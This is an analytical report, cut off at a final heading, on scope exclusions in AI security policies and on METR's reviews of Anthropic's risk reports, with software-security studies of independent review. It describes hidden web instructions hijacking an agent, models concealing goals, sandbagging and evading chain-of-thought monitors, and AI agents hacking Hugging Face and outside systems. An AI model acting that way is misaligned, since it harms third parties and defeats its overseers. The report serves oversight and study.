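OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on a user's own computer, where it can search the web and run commands. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* describes how an ordinary request to research a topic could go badly if one of the web pages contains hidden instructions. The agent might then run malicious commands, or read the user's secrets and publish them.

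OpenClaw's maintainers exclude most prompt injection attacks from their security policy. One version of the policy lists "Prompt injection attacks" among its exclusions. Another version excludes prompt injection unless the attack also bypasses a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox.

The narrower wording is clearly better, but how much it covers depends on each user's settings. The sandbox is off by default, which OpenClaw's maintainers describe as expected in a tool with one trusted user. With the sandbox off, a hidden instruction can make the agent run a command on the user's computer. Because the attack has no sandbox to bypass, it is out of scope unless it breaks some other rule. With the sandbox on, an attack that escapes it is in scope.

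The maintainers have understandable reasons for this policy. Prompt injection is a known weakness of language models, and the maintainers did not build those models and cannot patch them. They also have no budget to pay for reports, and could spend all their time reading new versions of the same attack. The policy works well for sorting bug reports, but less well for a user who wants to know whether the agent is safe to use on the web.

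Short policies can also be ambiguous. The software package *moe-reference* contains a policy with very similar text. Its list of common false alarms includes chains of prompt injection "without a boundary bypass", followed by a note that "prompt injection is out of scope". The first phrase excludes only some prompt injection attacks but the second excludes all of them, so a researcher who has used a hidden instruction to escape a sandbox could reasonably wonder whether to report it.

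The document for Outclaw, a small add-on for OpenClaw, excludes about as much as OpenClaw's does, but it is more helpful because it tells readers what to do about the exclusions. It explains that Outclaw stops the agent from writing outside its workspace through the agent's own tools, but that shell commands do not pass through Outclaw and have the user's full permissions. Under the heading "What to do instead", it tells the user to turn on OpenClaw's sandbox and gives the settings. It also lists adaptive prompt injection as a limit, although Outclaw's filter catches many simpler attempts.

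### Bug bounties and jailbreaks

Larger companies' bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, also have scope statements. Google (2023) based its scope on who is harmed. It accepted prompt injections that are invisible to the victim and change the victim's account. It excluded jailbreaks in a user's own session, where the person who sees the bad output also asked for it.

Google later set up a separate AI bounty that excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that Google said it cares about these problems but does not think a bounty is the right way to handle content issues, and that it asks people to report them inside the product. That reason suits jailbreaks but fits prompt injection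 less well, because an instruction that makes an agent change someone's account is more than a content problem. The label "prompt injections" drops the distinction the 2023 rules made between such attacks and content problems.

OpenAI (2026) launched a safety bounty in March that also excludes jailbreaks, though the company runs occasional private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks. The bounty accepts prompt injections that hijack a victim's agent if they work at least 50% of the time. The threshold saves staff from investigating flukes, but less reliable attacks can still succeed. An attacker who sends 20 people an injection that works 10% of the time has about an 88% chance of hijacking at least one agent, assuming the attempts are independent.

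A bounty's scope determines which reports a company will pay for, and the company may well defend against excluded attacks in other ways. If a programme does not accept jailbreaks, for example, a low number of jailbreak reports is not evidence that the model is safe from them.

### A missing condition in the Opus 4.6 report

A claim that is sound when the developer publishes it can become unsound when circumstances change. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 therefore includes a table that lists the assumptions its argument depends on, with examples of events that would undermine them. One example is a new model scoring above 60% on a test of covert sabotage. Another is credible evidence that a major government relies on an AI system heavily enough for the system to influence high-stakes decisions.

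In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR argued that the report omitted the assumption that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale. Such a developer might have weaker safeguards than Anthropic, which would give the model more opportunities for sabotage. METR noted that Anthropic's summer 2025 report had included this assumption. METR rated the omission a significant issue, meaning it adds real uncertainty to part of the argument without overturning the conclusion.

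The omission is surprising because, in the same report, Anthropic lists sabotage inside other AI developers as one of its eight routes to catastrophe and expects some of those developers to use Opus 4.6. It admits that it can monitor them much less well than its own staff. Its terms of service forbid customers from using Claude to build competing frontier models, but privacy limits its ability to enforce this, and it considers the rule only a weak protection. The missing condition therefore concerned something that could plausibly happen soon, and without it nobody has a stated reason to revisit the argument if it does.

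METR found a smaller problem of the same kind in the first version of Anthropic's report that it reviewed. Anthropic had limited its overall assessment to use of the model within the company. METR pointed out that this left out the case in which harmful behaviour spreads among copies of the model outside the company and then reaches the copies inside. METR dropped the objection after Anthropic revised the report.

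Anthropic says that its eight routes are not a complete list. It claims only that these routes, and others with similar causes and remedies, cover the "vast majority" of the relevant risk. This is useful because it puts a rough limit on the excluded risk, but it matters whether the majority is measured before or after safeguards. Suppose the listed routes account for 90% of the risk before safeguards, and the safeguards cut that part tenfold but don't reduce the rest. Of every 100 units of original risk, 9 remain inside the list and 10 outside it, so more than half of the remaining risk is in the part Anthropic did not analyse.

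### When an exclusion is useful

Developers have good reason to state exclusions, since none can test against everything. When a developer states its limits, critics can check them, as Shapiro and METR both did, and customers can look for protection elsewhere. Without such a statement, there are often exclusions that nobody has written down. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its filters against help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described this as the most serious item in the company's report. Readers of the earlier documents could not have allowed for the gap, because Anthropic had not noticed it.

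The case against scope statements is that developers choose the exclusions, and the threats they find hardest to handle may also be the most likely. For example, Anthropic's 2025 policy listed cyberattacks for continued study but set no threshold for them, partly because the same abilities might help defenders. Its August 2026 risk report still had no chapter or rating for them. According to the security blog rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), cyberattacks nevertheless drove more of the changes in that report than anything else, affecting the misalignment rating, the monitoring and the security of model weights. Anthropic does have safeguards against misuse for hacking, so the subject was hardly hidden, but someone who read only the ratings would have missed it.

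Reviewers also exclude some risks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but left out "all forms of indirect undermining of human control". URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026) quotes this exclusion and argues that it may cover the most important near-term risk. METR did state the exclusion explicitly, so readers know that its findings concern direct and rapid takeovers.

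These cases suggest that a useful exclusion should do four things. It should describe the threat precisely enough that a reader can tell what falls under it, which the label "prompt injection" often fails to do. It should give the reason, because "this is unlikely" suggests that the excluded risk is small, while "we cannot stop this" suggests that it may be large. It should identify who now bears the risk, so that they can act on it. And it should state what would void the claim, so that people know when to reassess it.

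| Exclusion or limit | Threat | Reason | Who bears the risk | What would void the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Determined attackers, Windows 2000 profile | Named | Assumes well-behaved users | Left to the customer to work out | Partly: a network under mixed management |
| Insiders with access to weights, ASL-3 | Named, but the number of people is missing | Given, though open to dispute | Not stated | Partly: higher thresholds call for stronger security |
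| Prompt injection, OpenClaw's narrower wording | Named | One trusted user | The user, who can turn on a sandbox | Not stated |
| Shell commands, Outclaw | Named | They do not pass through the tool | The user, with instructions | Not stated |
| Other AI developers' use of Opus 4.6 | Named | Terms of service and likely detection | Partly the other developers | Missing, as METR pointed out |

None of the five has all four parts. The most common gap is in the last column, perhaps because authors write scope statements for the day of publication. The third part is also easy to neglect, and it can fail even when everyone acts sensibly. An add-on's author could reasonably refer reports of prompt injection to OpenClaw. OpenClaw's maintainers would then close most of them as out of scope, which would leave the user bearing the risk without anyone having said so.

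An exclusion can pass the test and still contain most of the danger, so a developer that has even a rough estimate of the excluded risk should publish it. In the example at the start, a company that knew about the 8% would probably spend its next safety budget on reducing it, while one that knew only about the 1% might not spend anything. Experimental economists have tested whether readers take in such a statement.

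## What outside reviewers found in developers' own risk reports

When a developer misses a threat or overstates a result, an outside reviewer may notice. The most detailed record of this comes from METR, a non-profit evaluator that published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, or sections of them, between October 2025 and November 2026. The record covers only one reviewer and one fairly open developer, so it may make outside review look more effective than it generally is. But in several of the reviews, METR split Anthropic's argument into claims and gave a verdict on each, so the verdicts can be counted.

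### Verdicts claim by claim

METR rates claims on up to three scales. It asks whether Anthropic presented its evidence clearly and completely, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR believes the claim. METR can use any evidence for the last rating, including its own tests, so it can agree with a claim that it thinks Anthropic argued badly. It also grades each objection as minor, significant or critical. A critical objection would make METR disagree with the main conclusion.

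Three of the reviews contain a full set of verdicts. The earliest, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In March 2026 METR reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6. In May it published its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the part of Anthropic's February report about AI systems doing research by themselves.

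| Review | Claims | Agree | Mostly agree | Uncertain | Disagree | Significant problems in the reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot report, October 2025 | 16 | 14 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | 15 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Automated research section, May 2026 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 36 | 28 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 13 |

METR agreed or mostly agreed with 34 of the 36 claims, rejected none, and never recorded a critical objection, but it found significant problems in the reasoning behind 13 of them. The share of claims with such problems rose from one review to the next. This is weak evidence that Anthropic's reports were getting worse, because METR chose which sentences to treat as claims, the last review has only five claims, and Opus 4.6 was more capable than Opus 4, so the same reassurance needed better evidence.

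Someone who reads only the final review will also underestimate how much the reviewer found, because it is published after a round of corrections. An earlier draft of the pilot review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response. METR likewise reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, dated 11 February and 3 March.

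### What a model could be hiding

In the pilot, Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 often fails at tasks needing more than tens of minutes of independent work, cannot reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, and is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next. METR agreed with the first claim and mostly agreed with the other two.

METR's main objection was about hidden reasoning. Models like Opus 4 write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a developer can monitor that text for signs of bad intent. Anthropic argued that if a model were planning something complicated, the plan would show up there. METR replied that a model might act on a misaligned goal without writing it down, and called this kind of reasoning "instinctual". METR still thought this unlikely in Opus 4, because the model's abilities were limited and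 earlier models had not behaved that way.

Some of METR's smaller objections were to non sequiturs. Anthropic had cited the model's vulnerability to jailbreaks and prompt injection as a sign that it could not carry out very complex plans. METR thought this was barely evidence, since a capable system can also be easy to fool. Anthropic had also argued that a misaligned model would gain little by pretending to be weak, because its developer would then give it fewer opportunities to do harm. METR countered that a model might want to mislead researchers about the trend in capabilities while it waited for a better opportunity.

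By the time of Opus 4.6, Anthropic was relying more on its alignment assessment, a collection of tests, monitoring and studies of the model's internal workings. It claimed that the assessment had found no evidence of dangerous goals, and that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from it. METR agreed with the first claim but was uncertain about the second, the only one of the 15 claims it did not at least mostly endorse. The second claim is crucial because finding no evidence of dangerous goals means little if the model could have hidden them.

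METR had two reasons to doubt the assessment. It expected that the model could recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, and Anthropic had not studied in depth how this affected the results. People had also seen Opus 4.6 do clearly misaligned things that the assessment had not caught. These were mild, but the assessment might have missed more serious ones too.

METR's other major disagreement was about the limits of the model's abilities. Anthropic's main evidence was a small staff survey, which METR discussed again in May. Anthropic had made few predictions about which long tasks the model would fail at, so there was little a test could disprove. It also had not trained the model to hide its intentions before measuring how well it could do so, and that training might have produced a much higher score.

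In its August report, Anthropic lists both worries among the limitations of its argument. It says that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than it believes, and that its models may have stronger covert capabilities. METR's criticism may have helped persuade Anthropic to include these worries, though many people would have thought of them by August.

METR was more easily satisfied with the list of threats. The pilot listed nine routes by which sabotage could lead to catastrophe, and the Opus 4.6 report listed eight, omitting leaks that sabotage the developer. Both times, METR agreed that showing a low risk on every listed route would show a low risk overall. The omitted route may never have mattered much, but if it did, METR accepted an incomplete list the second time.

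### A survey of 16 employees

The May review contains the clearest example of a weak argument for a conclusion the reviewers accepted. In its February report, Anthropic considered whether an AI that could do research by itself might speed up AI development or weapons research beyond what anyone could manage. It concluded that the risk of a catastrophe of this kind from Opus 4.6, or from any less capable Anthropic model, was very low.

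Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research in important fields, and Anthropic considered this enough to treat the risk as low for the time being. It used AI research as the early indicator for the other fields. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was not close to full automation and that the risk was very low, but it was uncertain whether the first claim was enough to establish the second.

Anthropic's models were scoring near the top of most of its automated tests, so the tests were no longer very informative and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model could.

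The survey's lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, an alarming estimate, Anthropic could still have reported the same unanimous "unlikely". METR suggested adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

Five people at first chose an answer other than "unlikely", as Anthropic had disclosed in the system card for Opus 4.6. The company messaged them directly and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One never directly answered the question, but Anthropic judged that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted them as a no.

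| | Below 50% | Another answer | No direct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First answers | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| After the follow-up | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| As Anthropic reported it | 16 | 0 | 0 |

In its original review, METR rated the miscount a significant issue. It dropped the objection from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. One person out of 16 hardly changes the result, but the word "none" was wrong, and the argument relied mostly on the survey.

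The follow-up messages may have distorted the result more. Anthropic contacted people whose answers implied a higher risk, but not those whose answers implied a lower one. If some of the other eleven had also misread the question, nobody would have found out, so the corrections could only make the risk look lower. METR rated this a minor issue because the summaries it received, without the conversations themselves, gave it no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

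The survey's wording was slanted in the same direction. Its title mentioned ASL-4, Anthropic's name for a higher level of capability and the stronger safeguards that go with it. The introduction told staff that their answers were a main input to deciding whether the model had reached that level. A heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this might anchor people towards low answers.

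METR also doubted that employees can judge such things well, even with a neutral questionnaire, and cited its own experience with randomised trials. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. That error would make a survey overstate what AI can do. The trial therefore suggests that Anthropic staff's answers about Opus 4.6 could be far off in either direction, but not that they underrated the model.

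The step from "not fully automated" to "low risk" also had problems. Anthropic gave no argument that AI research would be automated before, say, weapons research, although METR thought this was probably true. Progress could also become dangerously fast well before full automation. Suppose choosing research directions takes 10% of researchers' time and carrying out the work takes 90%. If AI made carrying out the work almost instant, research could go up to ten times as fast with humans still choosing every direction. Experiments take computing time, so the real gain would be smaller, but a survey about replacing whole researchers could easily fail to detect it.

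METR said it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of other evidence. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 suggested the model was not capable enough, and the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had substantially automated any relevant field. Anthropic also shared examples of the model's mistakes and some internal measurements, which METR found useful but not sufficient.

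"METR agreed" is therefore a poor summary of the review. The review also relied on months of public use, which came after the release. METR had used similar evidence in March, when it said that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not been deployed for weeks without major incidents. This is good evidence for a model already in use, but a reviewer deciding before release would not have it. It would also be much weaker evidence for a model that the developer used only internally, where a speed-up in research could go unreported.

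### A threshold close to two

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August report, with very different access for each. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low, much as in the earlier reviews.

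In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. These judgements are compatible because developers set early warning thresholds to be crossed before the danger arrives.

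The disagreement was about how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In public, Anthropic described the speed-up as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR worked through the private figures for one leading indicator and got a speed-up of 1.97.

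If the true value were equally likely to be above or below 1.97, with a standard error of 0.3, the chance that it exceeded 2 would be 46%. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower this chance, but it would still be higher than a reader would guess from "not yet". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The staff survey had a similar fault. In both cases, Anthropic told readers which side of a threshold the result was on, when they needed to know how far it was from the threshold.

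METR also made its own estimate in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had unusually good access, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Brinsa, Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers between 12 August and 29 October. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

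Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. In the main analysis, scores on an index that combines many benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, most of which fitted the data about equally well.

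This differs slightly from the number Anthropic was reporting, because models can improve faster for reasons other than help from AI. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October. On METR's central figures, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate, though the range around that estimate is wide.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, was less cautious than the organisation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes her view that, based on the assessment and Anthropic's policy, the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appears to have been crossed already. If she is right, this is the closest METR's reviews come to reversing a conclusion, although it concerns a warning level and not the risk rating.

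### Advice to OpenAI, and the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI used outside reviewers at an earlier stage for gpt-oss, the downloadable model that it had retrained to be as dangerous as possible. It gave METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang a draft of the paper describing the experiment, along with some unpublished details. OpenAI reported in the gpt-oss model card that it had acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent.

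Several of the changes improved the experiment itself. OpenAI added a test of fixing laboratory protocols, using material that the model could not have seen in training, and replaced an outdated virology test. It also explained more clearly what resources it assumed an attacker would have. The reviewers thought another set of questions about laboratory protocols covered real troubleshooting poorly, but OpenAI declined to drop it because it had few alternatives. OpenAI also declined to make wider use of a method in which the model attempts a task many times and keeps the best result, because a trial on one test had led it to expect little gain.

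Some of these refusals look reasonable, but a determined attacker would try the method of repeated attempts. Still, the advice came early enough for OpenAI to run new experiments before releasing the model. METR's reviews of the Opus 4.6 reports appeared after people were using the model, so the reviews could improve the next report but not the decision to release.

Investigating an incident is a different kind of review because the outsider starts from what happened, not from the developer's argument. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By late August, OpenAI had published a technical report about the incident, and METR had published an investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit.

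Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, compared OpenAI's report with METR's account. OpenAI's report contained one important new fact and some sensible plans for better training, supervision and incident response. But it left most of the open questions unanswered, and Mowshowitz saw little self-reflection in it about the company's decisions, safety culture or approach to alignment. METR's account was far more alarming, both about how the models had behaved and about how unaware the people around them had been. Mowshowitz had expected trouble of this kind and is therefore a receptive reader of the more alarming account, but still found the details worse than expected.

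In September, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to the US Senate about the incident and patterns across the industry (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). He stressed that policymakers need reliable information about what people have observed AI systems do.

### Sorting the findings

The findings about Anthropic fall into four types: wrong facts, weak inferences, missing threats or conditions, and wrong conclusions. The table covers the individual objections in the May review and the main ones in three others. It leaves out one minor objection from May that METR withdrew after Anthropic agreed to make revisions.

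| Review | Wrong fact | Weak inference | Missing threat or condition | Wrong conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| March 2026 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| May 2026 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| November 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1, possibly |
| Total | 2 | 9 | 2 | 1, possibly |

In the May row, the miscounted employee is a wrong fact, and fast progress without full automation is a missing threat. The six weak inferences concern the answer scale, the follow-ups, the wording, the number of respondents, their calibration, and the use of AI research as an early indicator for other fields. Someone else might call the last of these a missing threat. The missing condition in March concerns other AI developers using Claude at scale. Sorting these findings involves some arbitrary choices, but weak inferences would be the most common by a wide margin on any reasonable count.

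That is partly because of how METR worked. A reviewer who reads an argument closely can see that a scale stopping at 50% cannot support "very low". This takes no secret documents beyond the questionnaire, which METR needed Anthropic to share. Finding an unlisted threat takes imagination and knowledge of the company, and finding a wrong fact usually takes the raw data.

Outside reviewers may not have reversed any of Anthropic's conclusions because those conclusions were right. They were not especially bold, since few people thought that Opus 4 was about to cause a catastrophe. There hasn't been one so far, but that supports the conclusions less than it seems to. A model with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, which almost nobody would call very low, would still have a 95% chance of not causing one.

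The conclusions are also hard to refute because they contain no numbers, and the ratings are too vague for a reviewer's agreement with them to mean much. Anthropic called the sabotage risk from Opus 4 "very low but not negligible". Even METR used these terms loosely. In the summary of its pilot review, it agreed that the risk was "low", and a few pages later it agreed that the risk from use inside the company was "very low". Anthropic doesn't clearly separate the two ratings either. According to The Next Web, it raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August 2026 to reflect uncertainty, while saying that its arguments probably still supported "very low".

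### Errors that only the developer could find

METR found most of the weak inferences by reading and asking questions, but it learned of both factual errors from Anthropic. The company disclosed in correspondence that one survey respondent had never directly answered. It also disclosed problems with its experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, and said the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model's ability to sabotage, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected problems.

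Anthropic also found the most serious known gap in the February report, which was that contractors' chats lacked biological-weapons filters. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had not considered the platforms for these chats a source of risk, although about 50,000 people had access to them. Anthropic has since corrected a February risk rating from "very low" to "low", although it found no clearly concerning misuse when it searched the conversations.

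METR had not reviewed the sections on chemical and biological weapons, but it might well have missed this gap even if it had. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging, so there were no flagged conversations to hand over, and finding the problem would have meant going back to the raw transcripts. Anthropic drew the same lesson METR had drawn from the sabotage experiments, and said there was now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

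Preparing for a review can uncover errors too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff found the fourth in a set that the search had missed. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

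The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. METR later reviewed the sabotage report on that model and cited the absence of major incidents in its favour. METR was referring to public use, and this incident occurred in a security test, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote. But it was relevant to the review, and neither the report's author nor METR knew about it at that point.

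A review by one of Anthropic's own models suggests how much access matters. For the August report, Anthropic also had an instance of Mythos 5 check whether the draft misrepresented or omitted what the company knew, and let it search internal documents, Slack channels and code. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web. The model described the misalignment section as candid and largely faithful, but wrote that one part was more reassuring than the full record supported. A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

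Jurkovic and colleagues had only the report, so they could not check it against that record. Mythos 5 is far from independent. As it wrote at the start of its review, it is a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. A reviewer as independent as METR, with the access Mythos 5 had, would probably have found more than either did.

Without such access, reviewers have to rely on the developer's good faith. METR acknowledged after the pilot that its practices would not have been robust against a developer that tried to game the review. Readers have to rely on the developer's good faith too. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August report moderately reassuring, but only on the assumption that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". A less forthcoming developer could have withheld the information about the survey respondent and the flawed sabotage experiments,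 and METR's published reviews would have looked more favorable.

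## What software security shows about independent reviewers

METR's reviews show that an outsider can find problems a developer missed, but not how many problems both missed, because nobody has a complete list. Software researchers can measure what a reviewer misses by planting flaws in a program, or choosing a program whose flaws they already know, and counting how many the reviewer reports. They also have years of records on which flaws were found by a company's own staff and which by outsiders.

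The findings are mostly favorable to outside review, but very little of this research measures the effect of independence itself. Outsiders may help because they are more skilled than the author, increase the number of reviewers, or haven't seen the work before. A developer could get some of each of these benefits from its own staff.

### What a single reviewer finds

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 web developers to review by hand the code of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. One type was SQL injection, in which an attacker gets the database to run commands entered where the application expects ordinary text. None of the developers found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so the number of vulnerabilities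 a reviewer reports is a poor guide to how careful the reviewer was.

The 30 developers were all new to the code, so an outside perspective was clearly not enough. But the experiment measured individual skill and did not include the application's authors or their colleagues, so it cannot show whether outsiders do better than insiders.

A later experiment with 146 participants looked at one kind of flaw, a failure to check input safely. As in Oliveira and colleagues' study, many participants who missed the flaw at first found it once they were warned it was there, but 60 still could not find it. An outside reviewer with the same gap in knowledge would presumably miss it too.

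### More contributors and more reviewers

In the kernel, or core, of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4, files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times as likely to have a known vulnerability as files that fewer developers had changed (Meneely and Williams, 2009). Meneely and Williams used the project's logs to see who had changed each file, and compared this with the kernel's known vulnerabilities. They were testing Linus's law, a saying among open-source programmers that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", which suggests adding more reviewers when one misses a lot.

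This is weaker evidence against Linus's law than it looks. The developers were contributors, so they could add flaws as well as notice them. Large and important files also attract more contributors, and probably more people looking for vulnerabilities.

*An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* is more relevant here because it counts reviewers. In the Chromium browser project, files with more reviewers were again more likely to be vulnerable, even after allowing for file size. Files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously worked on fixing vulnerabilities.

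A project may well assign more reviewers to code that already looks risky, so the first result does not show that extra reviewers do harm. The second result has a similar problem, since experienced reviewers do not choose files at random. Still, it fits the other evidence that knowing what a vulnerability looks like matters more than the number of reviewers. Neither study measures independence, because the reviewers worked on the same project as the people who wrote the code.

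### In-house testers and outside hackers

In 2018, researchers interviewed 25 people who look for flaws in software. Some were testers, who usually work on a product before its release, and others were hackers, who usually look for vulnerabilities afterwards, often for bug bounties. The two groups described similar ways of working. The researchers attributed the groups' different results largely to differences in experience and security knowledge. If that is right, hackers mainly contribute knowledge, and a company could get much of it by training its testers. But the researchers relied on interviews and did not measure what each group would find in the same program.

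Bug bounties provide counts of reported vulnerabilities. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined about three years of bounties for two web browsers.

| | Chrome | Firefox |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | about $580,000 | about $570,000 |
| Bounties paid | 501 | 190 |
| Average cost per bounty | about $1,160 | about $3,000 |
| Share of patched vulnerabilities in security advisories that came from the programme | 28% | 24% |

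About a quarter of these vulnerabilities came from the bounty programmes, although both browsers also had their own developers looking at the code. The developers might later have found some of the flaws reported through the programmes, and outsiders may have reported some of the other three quarters without claiming a bounty. Both programmes still compared favourably with the cost of hiring full-time security researchers. Later research on two bounty platforms found that the average programme cost less per year than two additional software engineers.

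A bounty combines the possible advantages of outside reviewers. It attracts specialists, pays them for results, and reaches many more people than a company could employ. Most recipients in Finifter and colleagues' data had received only one reward, so the number of participants probably accounted for much of the benefit.

Outsiders also seem to find different types of vulnerabilities from internal teams. Later research on Chromium and Firefox compared the vulnerabilities that bounty hunters found, those that internal teams found and those that attackers exploited, and the types differed significantly between the three groups. The research concluded that bounty hunters complement internal teams, and that programmes should steer hunters towards the types that attackers use. Independent reviewers may therefore find different problems from the developer without finding the ones an attacker would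 exploit.

### NASA's independent verifiers

NASA has come closer to testing independence itself. NASA's safety office defines independent verification and validation (IV&V) as checks throughout development by an organisation that is neither the software's developer nor its acquirer (quoted in Zelkowitz and Rus, 2004). This is stricter than the usual idea of an outsider, since a bank that tested an AI model before buying it would not count as independent.

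Studies of independent verification and validation (IV&V) have had mixed results. *A practical experience with independent verification and validation* describes a trial by the Software Engineering Laboratory, a research group linked to NASA, on two medium-sized flight dynamics projects. The laboratory compared them with two similar past projects on productivity, reliability and ease of maintenance, and found that IV&V improved neither the process nor the product.

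*Reducing the Mean Time to Remove Faults Through Early Fault Detection* (1996) was more favourable to IV&V. Two groups built a software system from the same requirements, and one group had an IV&V team. That group detected faults earlier and took less time on average to remove them. *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* describes a study with the same design, which NASA's Langley Research Center funded to check whether the advertised benefits of IV&V were real.

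All these samples are very small. When a study compares two projects with two others, or one group with another, one unusually good programmer could decide the result. In the two-group study, the group with an IV&V team also had more people, so any advantage might have come from extra work rather than independence.

Data from NASA's ordinary projects would not easily settle the question either. According to *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program*, a summary from the agency's inspector general, NASA chooses projects for IV&V by how likely they are to fail and how bad a failure would be. Projects with IV&V could therefore fail more often than the rest even if IV&V prevented many failures.

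Zelkowitz and Rus judged independent verification and validation (IV&V) successful on the Space Shuttle. In *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), the National Research Council argues that the number of discrepancies found is an important indicator of success but should not be the only one. It argues that the greatest value of verification comes from the interaction between verifiers and developers, because constant feedback improves the software from the beginning. This supports bringing in reviewers early, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. But verifiers who talk to the developers every day will probably pick up some of their assumptions.

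To isolate independence, researchers would have to compare reviewers of equal skill, with equal time and information, who differed only in whether they belonged to the author's organisation. None of these studies did that. They support adding skilled reviewers who look for different things, and they leave open how much of the benefit would survive if those reviewers were employees. (Employment and payment can also affect what reviewers are willing to report, which is a separate problem.)

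### Programs that failed together

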